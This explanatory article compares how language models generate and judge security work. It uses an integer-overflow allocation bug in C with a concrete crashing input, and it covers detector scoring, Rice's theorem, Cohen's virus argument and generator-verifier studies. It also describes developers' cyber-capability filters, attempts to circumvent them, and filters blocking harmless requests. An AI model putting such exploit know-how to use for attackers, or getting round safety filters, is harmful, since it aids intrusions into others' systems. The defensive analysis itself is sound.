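# Generating versus judging: language models on security tasks

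## Writing and judging in security work

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a user's input. A user can ask it to write an answer from scratch, such as a function, an essay or a proof, which researchers call generation. The same model can also be given an existing answer and asked whether it is any good, which is called judging, verification or discrimination.

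Computer security requires both writing and judging. Programmers ask models to write code and to check code for flaws. An attacker wants a model to write something that breaks into a system, while a defender wants to know whether a strange message or log entry is an attempted break-in. A model that is good at one of these jobs isn't necessarily good at the others, and the difference affects how safely a developer can release it.

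### Why people expect judging to be easier

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traces the expectation that judging is easier than generating to several sources. One is that people who cannot recall a name can often pick it out of a list. Another is the belief behind the P versus NP problem in computer science, that some puzzles take far longer to solve than their solutions take to check. A third is that plenty of people can tell that Shakespeare wrote well but cannot write like him. Language models also have a more specific reason to find judging easier, because a yes-or-no verdict is a single choice between two words, while a written answer takes many choices, and any of them can be wrong.

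Davidson and colleagues tested the expectation on 150 facts they had invented, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have been trained on them before. They then trained eight open models on sentences stating those facts. The models could recognise the facts as true, and reject false variants, before they could state them. When the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

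But the models' judging also had a weakness. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a question with a new one, the models learned to give only the new answer but still accepted both as correct. How well a model appears to judge also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In code security, many wrong answers are plausible because a flawed program can differ from a sound one by a single line.

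### Vulnerabilities, exploits and crashes

The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do what it should not. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as running commands on someone else's machine. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a short list of definitions, distinguishes the exploit, which is a tool, from the attack, which is the harmful act.

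A crashing input is an intermediate step between a vulnerability and an exploit. It triggers the flaw and stops the program but does not yet give an attacker control, which can take much more work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 5 includes a test that scores this progress. A model earns 0.2 for a crash from a memory error, 0.4 to 0.8 for increasing control over what the program writes to memory and where, and 1.0 only for taking over the order in which the program runs its instructions.

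Usage is looser than these definitions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos models, distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits and warns against conflating them. Yet it counts crashing a program as a use of an exploit, and its index, made up mostly of exploit-building benchmarks, includes CyberGym, where a model only has to cause a crash. A score for "exploitation" can therefore mean anything from crashing a program to taking control of it.

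Security researchers also sort vulnerabilities by the kind of mistake behind them, usually using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Each category on the list is called a CWE class. One class is SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up as part of a database command. Another is integer overflow (*CWE-190*). Whether a particular program contains one of these mistakes in a form anyone could exploit is a separate question.

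### A worked example

Suppose a programmer wants a function in the language C that reads n whole numbers and returns them as an array. The request comes from *Broken by Default* (2026), by Blain and Noiseux, who studied flaws in code that models write. Before it can store the numbers, the function has to reserve memory for them, and the natural line is

`malloc(n * sizeof(int))`

`malloc` reserves a given number of bytes, and `sizeof(int)` is the size of one integer, normally 4 bytes. For n = 10, the function correctly gets 40 bytes.

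The trouble starts with large n. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number is 2^32 − 1, about 4.3 billion. Anything beyond it wraps round to zero and starts again, like the odometer of an old car. Take n = 2^30 + 1:

n × 4 = 2^32 + 4, which wraps round to 4.

So the function reserves 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and then tries to store more than a billion integers. The second one is written outside the reserved memory.

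The effect depends on what is stored there. MITRE lists a crash, corrupted data and an attacker running their own code as possible consequences. It also shows the same multiplication in real software, with an excerpt from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. When the count is exactly 2^30, the product is 0, and the program then writes to a buffer that has no room.

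The fix is to check n before the multiplication and reject anything above 1,073,741,823, the largest count whose product fits in 32 bits. On a machine that multiplies in 64 bits, 2^32 + 4 doesn't wrap. The same line of code can therefore be a vulnerability on one machine and harmless on another, which makes it hard to assess for a judge who sees only the line.

### Four tasks, two comparisons

A language model could face four different tasks here.

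1. Write the function safely. The model gets the programmer's request, which does not mention overflow, and has to add the check unprompted.
2. Say whether given code is flawed. The model gets the function and a question about it. One bad value of n is enough to justify "flawed", but "sound" has to hold for every n.
3. Produce an input that triggers the flaw. In this case the input is a number, 2^30 + 1. It may do no more than crash the program, and an exploit would take further work.
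4. Recognise an attempt to use the flaw. The model may never see the function. It sees a message or log entry that announces a billion items, and has to decide whether someone is attacking or whether the sender simply has a bug.

The tasks form two comparisons between generation and judging. The first compares writing the function with reviewing the code, and the second compares producing the input with recognising the attempt. The stakes differ, so whether models are better at generation or at judging in security is not a single question.

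| Comparison | Generation | Judging | What better judging would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | Writing the function safely | Saying whether given code is flawed | A model could catch mistakes in its own code on a second look |
| Exploits | Producing a crashing input or a full exploit | Saying whether code is flawed, or recognising an attempt to use the flaw | A model could help defenders without being much use to attackers |

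Whether a model is better at judging secure code than writing it does not show whether the same is true for exploits. Suppose a model leaves a security check out of a function it writes, but points to the missing check when someone shows it the same function. The model has judged secure code better than it wrote it. The check is only a line or so long, and the model can explain why it belongs there, so the model presumably left it out because nothing in the request called for it. A request for an exploit is explicit, but the work can take a long series of exact steps, any of which can fail. A model could therefore be careless about safe code and excellent at exploits, or the reverse.

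The exploit comparison also depends on how much the generator must do. For the allocation flaw, a good explanation nearly provides the crashing input, since anyone who can explain that the product wraps once n reaches 2^30 can name a number that large. It would be hard to remove a model's ability to produce that input without also removing its ability to explain the flaw. Turning a crash into control of the program takes skills that the explanation does not contain, so a usable gap between judging and generating is more likely there.

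### How to score a judge

A judge can go wrong in two ways, by missing a flaw or by raising an alarm over nothing, and it takes two numbers to describe that:

- recall = real flaws or attacks that the judge flags ÷ all real flaws or attacks
- false-alarm rate = harmless items that the judge flags ÷ all harmless items

Recall alone is almost worthless as evidence, because a judge can score 100% by flagging everything. Some studies still measure only recall. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used a test set in which every function was vulnerable, so accuracy was the same as recall and false alarms were impossible.

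In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) built a system of four automated checkers around a language model and ran it on 202 pieces of Python code, 100 vulnerable and 102 repaired. The system gave a warning whenever its security checker or its correctness checker found a problem. Its recall was 82.7%, slightly above that of a GPT-3.5 model specially trained for the task. But its false-alarm rate was 85.0%, so it flagged repaired code slightly more often than vulnerable code.

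| Version of Rajan's system | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.7% | 85.0% | −2.3 points |
| Without looking up similar known examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | −2.1 points |
| Weighted vote among the checkers | 37.7% | 35.3% | +2.4 points |

A judge that flags at random has a difference of about zero in the last column, whatever its recall, and all three versions are near zero. Changing the system affected how readily it gave warnings but barely improved its ability to tell the two kinds of code apart. This problem is easy to miss with F1, a popular score that combines recall with the share of warnings that are right. The full system's F1 was 61.4%, while flagging all 202 samples would have scored 66.2%.

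In this test, 48.8% of the model's warnings were right and 49.5% of the samples were vulnerable, so an engineer would have done as well by choosing samples at random. Rajan defends the high recall because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up only an engineer's time. That argument would be fair if the warnings were more informative. Rajan's explanation for the false alarms is that a vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by a single validation call, and the model reacts to the dangerous operation that both contain.

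A paired test builds this difficulty into the scoring. The judge sees a vulnerable piece of code and its repaired version, and gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that flags each piece at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one in four. In the allocation example, the pair is the function without the check and the function with it, and a judge that just reacts to a multiplication inside `malloc` will fail.

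A paired test differs from a defender's ordinary work, where nearly everything is harmless. Suppose one log entry in a thousand belongs to an attack, and a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. For every thousand entries, it will raise on average about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones. So when recognising attacks, even a small false-alarm rate can matter more than a few points of recall.

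### Whether a developer could remove one ability

If the abilities in the exploit comparison are separable, a developer could remove exploit writing and keep a model that is still useful to defenders.

In some domains, a model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that this is possible and reports an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Models learned to check these routes accurately but could not produce them. This is only partly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove exploit writing, because those models learned one ability without the other, while the developer may be starting with a model that has both.

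When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It also added filters to the model, and it still relies heavily on filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes filters that block most cyber work on the generally available models and three tiers of wider access for which security professionals can apply. The company restricts access because the capabilities a security team needs to find and fix a vulnerability can also help an attacker exploit it.

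With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more common among attackers. Both searches are judging, so these filters do not follow the line between generation and judging. The filters also raise false alarms by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get round the filters, while the company works to reduce these false alarms.

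Removing a model's ability to write exploits would be a stronger safeguard than a filter, if it worked, because someone who got past the filter still couldn't get an exploit from the model. But defenders use exploits too. Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms from Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real. If that is right, removing this ability would also make a model somewhat worse at judging flaws, at least where it could have checked them by running code.

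## What theory predicts about finding, checking and ruling out attacks

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, gives the most exact form of the belief that checking is easier than finding. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate it with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, uses the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships. But even among 1,000 people there are more than 10^263 ways to pick 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them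 all.

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution fast. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same. It remains open as of December 2026, but most computer scientists believe the classes differ.

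They have no proof that P ≠ NP, though, and one of their reasons, the many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, is now somewhat weaker. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints notes from two years earlier that cite those failures. The notes cite the same kind of failure in support of two other hardness conjectures, and both were disproved in October 2026. In their favor, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November and that the proof was checked by computer in the language Lean.

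For security, the more important feature of these problems is that a list of 300 names can prove that such a group exists, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that none does.

### Three kinds of checking

People use the word "checking" for three different tasks in security, and only one of them resembles checking a Sudoku.

| Task | What the judge claims | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
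| Checking a candidate exploit | This input has this effect | Running it |
| Saying that code is flawed | Some input has a harmful effect | One such input |
| Saying that code is safe | No input has a harmful effect | An argument that covers every input |

A candidate exploit is easy to check, even for someone who lacks the skill to write it. They can run it on a copy of the program and watch for the intended effect. The copy has to match the real target, since an input that overflows a 32-bit multiplication may do nothing on a 64-bit machine. Some exploits work only part of the time, so they need several runs.

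"This code is flawed" is an existence claim, so a single input that triggers the flaw proves it. For the allocation function in the worked example, n = 2^30 + 1 is such an input. Harmless runs prove very little, because the multiplication is correct for every n up to 1,073,741,823 and a tester could try more than a billion values without seeing it overflow. But a tester who drew n at random from all unsigned 32-bit numbers would hit an overflow three times out of four.

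A reviewer who receives only the code has no triggering input to start from. If the program's inputs have a fixed size and its running time has a limit, deciding whether such an input exists is an NP problem, with the input in the role of the 300 names. A reviewer who wants proof therefore has to find an input, even though people call the job checking. The P versus NP argument gives a reason to expect that checking a reviewer's evidence is easy, but not that code review itself is.

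"This code is safe" is a universal claim, so no single run can prove it. Testing every input is sometimes feasible. At a million runs a second, testing all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit n would take about 72 minutes, but testing every pair of such numbers would take more than half a million years. The claim also covers every kind of mistake. A function with a perfect overflow check can still fail if `malloc` finds no free memory and the code doesn't handle that case.

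Herley (2016) describes an inherent asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*: an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure. People tend to overlook that this also makes it impossible to disprove a claim that a system is insecure, as Herley says in the interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*.

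An attack can show that a judge was wrong to clear flawed code, but even years without an attack can't show that a judge was wrong to flag sound code. This makes judges harder to train and grade. If they learn from this kind of feedback, they will probably learn to warn too much. Asking for a triggering input with each warning helps, because a tester can run the input and reject it if it doesn't trigger the flaw. The asymmetry also affects the answer key of a paired test, where "repaired" means only that the known flaw is gone.

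### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a tool that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `malloc`.

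The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. Now suppose that someone had a perfect tool for the question "can this program write outside its memory?" Take any program A and any input to it, and build a new program T that does two things in order:

1. It simulates A on that input, inside a sandbox where A cannot touch anything else.
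2. It then deliberately writes outside its own memory.

T reaches the bad write only if A's run ends. The tool's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether A halts, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. (Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the results that programs compute, and a stray write to memory isn't quite that, but the same construction works.)

The impossibility is also one-sided. A tester could keep running the program on more inputs, for longer each time, and would eventually find a bad write if there is one. If there isn't, the search might never end, and the tester would never know when to stop.

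### Cohen's argument about viruses

Rice's theorem concerns program behaviour in general. Fred Cohen, a pioneer of research on computer viruses, made a similar argument about recognising malicious programs in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. For any program, it returns "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
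2. Then someone could write a program CV, for "contradictory virus", that runs D on CV itself.
3. CV infects other programs if D returns "not a virus", and leaves them alone if D returns "virus".
4. Suppose D returns "virus". CV then infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D returns "not a virus". CV then infects other programs, so it is a virus, and D is wrong again.
6. D has no third answer to give, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

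CV is tailored to one detector, so a different detector might classify it correctly. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's result and a stronger one, that there are viruses no error-free detector can catch.

A detector that watches what a program does, instead of reading its code, still can't reliably identify viruses. Cohen points out that a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. By his definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Whether an action is an attack can depend on what counts as legitimate use, which someone has to define before any detector can look for attacks.

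### What the proofs leave open

Both proofs concern a judge that is right about every possible program. Nobody has ever had such a judge, and defenders can achieve a lot without one.

Defenders can accept errors. One kind of tool warns whenever it cannot rule out a flaw, so it misses nothing but raises many false alarms. Another warns only when it has found an input that triggers the flaw, which avoids false alarms but misses many flaws. Cohen was willing to flag many harmless programs, and even to miss some viruses, to catch a large number of others. He also saw that an attacker who knows a fixed detection threshold can stay below it.

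Defenders can also restrict what programs can do. Whole numbers in Python grow as needed and do not wrap round, so the overflow in the allocation example cannot happen in ordinary Python arithmetic. In the abstract of a longer paper, Cohen (1984) lists systems without general-purpose computation among the few that could be protected from viruses, though he thought only systems with limited sharing were of practical interest.

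Finally, they can prove that a particular program is safe. For the repaired allocation function, the core of the proof is one line:

if n ≤ 1,073,741,823, then 4n ≤ 4,294,967,292 < 2^32.

The product never wraps, so the function reserves 4n bytes, exactly what n integers need. A full proof would also have to handle negative counts and a failed `malloc`, but this one line of algebra covers more than a billion values without running the program. A computer can check such a proof step by step, so a "safe" verdict with a proof is about as easy to check as an exploit. Finding the proof may be hard, and Rice's theorem implies that no sound proof system has a proof for every safe program. If one did, a tool could decide whether any program is safe by searching for a proof and a triggering input in parallel, since one of the searches would always succeed.

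This also gives the writer of a program an advantage over its judge, contrary to the usual expectation. The writer can choose a form that is easy to get right, such as putting the same check before every allocation, but the judge has to assess any code submitted, including code that reaches the same result in an unusual way. A programmer with good habits could consistently write safe functions and still be unable to tell whether someone else's function is safe.

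### Whether a judge has to build the attack

If judging code requires building the attack, a model that cannot write exploits cannot judge code properly either, and the plan to remove the ability to write exploits while keeping the ability to judge code is unlikely to work. But a reviewer may also recognise a familiar mistake without working out what harm it could do.

In the allocation example, a reviewer who distrusts any multiplication inside `malloc` will be right about the flawed function but wrong about the repaired one. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to ask whether any n can pass the checks and still overflow, which amounts to trying to construct the triggering input. So a reviewer can suspect a flaw just by recognising a pattern, but needs to do some generation to be sure.

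The amount of generation needed to confirm a flaw varies. The number 2^30 + 1 is enough to show that the flaw is real, so a model that lost the ability to turn crashes into working exploits could still confirm many flaws. It would do worse where only a full exploit shows that a bug matters.

Recognising an attempted attack requires less than building one. Cohen describes a virus that marks infected programs with the number 1234567 on their first line, and a detector that refuses to run any program with that line. The detector is a few lines long and could not write a virus of any kind. It fails as soon as the attacker changes the number. "Any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme," Cohen wrote, but any particular scheme can also be circumvented. A similarly simple check could flag a log entry that declares 2^30 + 1 items as suspicious. Replaying the entry against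 the allocation function would show that it triggers the flaw, but not whether the sender meant harm, so even perfect skill at building exploits would not fully settle whether the entry was an attack.

### Hard problems and capable models

The theoretical difficulty of these problems is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, because complexity theory mostly describes the worst case as inputs grow without limit, while programmers and attackers deal with particular programs.

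The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how far apart theory and practice can be. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so the refutation did not change how 3-SAT is solved in practice.

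Practice can also advance faster than theory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022, having an AI fill in the details of his proofs and verify them was still a distant dream. Although P versus NP remained open, within five years AI models were finding the proofs themselves, which he had failed to imagine.

Training can favour either generating or judging. A model trained on public code sees many unchecked memory allocations and may reproduce them, but it also learns to identify the mistake from security advisories and bug fixes, which would favour judging. Developers also train models by trial and error, rewarding successful attempts, and this works best where success is easy to measure. A computer can score an exploit by running it, but has no comparable way to score a verdict of "safe". Such training could therefore improve models'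 ability to write exploits more than their ability to recognise sound code.

So theory does not say which ability will come out ahead overall. It does suggest where the gaps should appear:

- Models should be much more reliable at checking a candidate exploit when they can run it than when they can only read it.
- Judges that rely on familiar patterns should do well on vulnerable code and badly on its repaired version. Requiring a triggering input should reduce their false alarms, at the price of more missed flaws.
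- Some models should write safe code more reliably than they can recognise safe code written by others, at least when the request reminds them to include the checks.
- Models should recognise familiar attacks even if they cannot carry them out, and lose much of that advantage when the attack is new or disguised.
- Training that removes exploit writing should do more damage to a model's ability to confirm a flaw than to its ability to suspect one.

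## Experiments that test both abilities on the same questions

The most direct way to compare generation with judging is to test one model on both, using the same questions. Outside security, researchers have done this with arithmetic, trivia, summaries and mathematical proofs. Their results seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they scored the model's judgments.

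### Early comparisons

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and write a critique explaining the flaw. The main task was summarising one aspect of a text, but they also used tasks that a computer can grade, such as adding two six-digit numbers. If a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, a yes-or-no judge only has to classify the sum as wrong, while a critic has to identify the second digit as the error and correct it to 4.

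To compare these abilities on one scale, researchers had each model write two answers and choose one, then measured how good the chosen answer was. Choosing by either a yes-or-no verdict or a critique gave better answers than choosing at random, except on tasks the models could not do at all. Verdicts worked better than critiques for summaries and the logic problem 3-SAT, so the models could apparently detect some flaws they could not name. Critiques worked better for addition and a reading test called RACE.

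The critiques had outside help, though, because a person or a program checked each one and discounted it if it was false, while nobody checked the verdicts. A code reviewer who has to supply an input that triggers the bug gets the same kind of help when someone runs the code on that input.

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, added people to the comparison. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading, summaries and common sense. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the correct answer from a list. On 7, this was true of both models. The models also often made mistakes on multiple-choice questions about passages they had just written, and people who read the same passages did better.

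The experiment shows that the models compared less well with people when choosing an answer from the list than when writing one. It does not show that the models were better at writing than at judging, because the two scores are not on the same scale. Crowdworkers decided whether a written answer was acceptable, and many different answers could pass, while a choice from the list had to match one fixed answer.

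On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both versions.

### Agreement is not accuracy

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model agrees with its own answer when asked to check it.

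A model that calls everything correct would be perfectly consistent, so the test was designed to make guessing score about 50%. On some tasks, the model was asked for both right and deliberately wrong answers, and it had to accept the first kind and reject the second when it saw them again. On the rest, it saw two options in random order and had to pick the one that matched its earlier answer.

| Task | What the model has to write | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B | Alpaca-30B after training |
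|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A sum or difference | 75.6% | 62.9% | 96.5% |
| Plan arithmetic | A change to one number that makes an equation reach a target | 62.0% | 71.2% | 97.0% |
| Prompt prioritisation | Text that fits a persona, despite a conflicting task | 52.0% | 49.0% | 98.0% |
| Question answering | An answer from memory | 95.3% | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Style transfer | A rewrite that is, for example, funnier | 94.3% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
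| Harmful questions | A harmless reply | – | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Average | | 75.8% | 65.1% | 94.1% |

GPT-4 has no score for harmful questions because it gave the same stock reply to all of them. Its consistency on prompt prioritisation was barely better than chance.

The last column comes from a training method that needs no answer key. Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B, an open model, answer questions and check its answers. They kept only the cases where the two agreed, trained the model on those, and repeated this twice. When they trained on all the cases instead, consistency did not improve. Accuracy also rose, by an average of 14% for generation and 6.5% for judging, probably because answers that survive a check are more often right. (*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) pursues a related idea, aligning a generator with its own validator.)

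On plan arithmetic, the model's consistency kept rising with further training even as its accuracy fell. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% after one round of training, then fell to 47.5% after three. Consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0% between the first round and the third. In security, a model that writes a vulnerable function and then declares it safe is also consistent, so high consistency doesn't show that its code is secure.

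### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, wanted to know whether a model can improve its results by judging its own work. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. The researchers grade one of these answers, picked at random. The average over all questions is S_gen, the generation score.
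3. The model sees all its answers to a question and chooses the best. The researchers grade that one, and the average is S_disc, the discrimination score.

The result is the difference between the two scores:

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

Suppose a model answers four questions four times each.

| Question | Right answers among the four | Average score of a random pick | Model's choice | Score of the choice |
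|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | Right | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | Right | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | Wrong | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | Wrong | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

Here DG-DIFF is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. If the model had chosen the one right answer to C, S_disc would have been 0.75 and DG-DIFF would have been +0.25, the maximum possible with these answers. Questions A and D cannot affect the difference, because every choice gives the same score.

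Jiang and colleagues ran this test on 14 models, including several versions of Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions). They report that 54 of 56 tests did not show that judging was better than generating. Their table has only 55 results, since they did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades. Of these differences, 28 are positive, 25 negative and two zero.

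| Model | Questions | S_gen | S_disc | DG-DIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | TriviaQA | 37.1 | 20.2 | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | TriviaQA | 53.2 | 56.4 | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | GSM8K | 42.5 | 36.6 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.3 | +0.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | TriviaQA | 28.7 | 34.5 | +5.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | TriviaQA | 52.7 | 56.9 | +4.2 |

The two exceptions are LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on TriviaQA. Stronger models tended to have larger differences, but the gains stayed small. Adding more examples to the prompt, or examples with worked reasoning, did not reliably change this.

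The last two rows are from the FLAN family, which Jiang and colleagues tested separately. Both models chose clearly better than random on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but Flan-T5-XXL did slightly worse than random on MT-Bench. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, which resembles writing, while these two learned largely by filling in gaps in a text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in results, but they warn that the training data also differed. This explanation remains a guess because they tested only two such models.

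### What DG-DIFF can and cannot show

A judge that picks at random has a DG-DIFF of about zero, because S_gen is itself the score of a random pick. The main result is therefore that the models' choices were hardly better than random. This is evidence against the idea that a model can improve its answers just by reviewing them. It doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at generating, because the test doesn't measure the two abilities in a common unit.

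It also makes the result for LLaMA-2 7B strange. A model that could not tell which answer was right would have stayed near 37.1, but LLaMA-2 7B fell to 20.2. Either the model favoured wrong answers, or it often failed to name a choice in the required format, which counted as choosing the worst answer. Jiang and colleagues say that the average rate of such failures was often below 5%, too low to explain a fall of this size.

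An experiment that fails to show an advantage does not prove that there is none. LLaMA-2 13B gained 2.1 points on TruthfulQA, but with only 817 questions this was not statistically significant. GPT-4-turbo already had 93.6% of its GSM8K answers right, so it could not have gained more than 6.4 points.

Saunders and colleagues also compared an answer chosen by the model with a random one, and choosing did improve the results. I think training is the most likely explanation.

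Their judges had learned from many graded answers (100,000 for the computer-graded tasks), while the models in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* had only a few examples in the prompt.

How well a model chooses among answers also depends on the wrong answers it is given. When the answers are its own, the wrong ones come from the same misunderstandings that will guide its choice. Jiang and colleagues tested this by making the wrong answers easier to reject. For TriviaQA they swapped in correct answers to other questions, and for GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. DG-DIFF rose on both, and on TriviaQA the models then chose far better than chance. Errors that a researcher plants in code may also be easier to spot, so a model that finds them could still miss the mistakes it tends to make itself.

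A right answer is also hard to find when it is rare. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that 16 attempts per problem included a right answer for 68.9% of problems, but automatic selection found one for only 38.0%. With eight attempts, the gap was smaller (22 points). This comparison is much harsher than DG-DIFF because it measures the selector against a perfect one rather than a random pick.

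The answer format alone can create a gap. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. The models averaged 0.67 when choosing a figure from ten options and 0.26 when producing the name themselves. The list contains the answer and allows lucky guesses. But a probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activations, scored 0.79 on the same ten-way choice, so the models held knowledge that they did not use when writing. A code reviewer usually has no list of options and must decide whether a single function is flawed.

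### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer. These reasoning models gain little from a separate check of their own answers, so the older result partly holds for them. One reason seems to be that they already check their work while writing.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured what would happen if a model kept answering until a judge accepted the answer:

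verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 57 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. That is a gain of only 4 points over the model's 60%, although the judge looks better when measured by its verdicts, 65% of which are correct. As with DG-DIFF, accepting answers at random produces no gain.

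The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% of the older models'. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but the result fits the idea that a reasoning model's generation score already reflects some judging. If so, a model that gains little from judging its own answers is not necessarily a poor judge.

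The same models were much better at judging answers from other model families. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful as judges of other families' work. Judges helped more with Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Other studies report that recent models judge better than they generate, but some of these comparisons are easy for the judge to win. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians then graded all 1,860 steps, of which 58% were correct. Each model also judged its own proofs, and on nearly every problem it labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a judge that calls every step correct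 is right as often as the writer was, so even a little skill will put the judge ahead.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the whole set imply that it caught about 44% of the wrong steps and raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of the correct ones. GPT-5's error rates on wrong and correct steps were much closer to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models.

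The wording of the task also changed the results. Pandit and colleagues asked judges either to name the first wrong step or to label every step as right or wrong, which also shows where the first error is. Labelling every step raised Gemini's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on flawed and sound proofs) from 52.5% to 66.1%. For some weaker models, it made little difference or lowered other scores.

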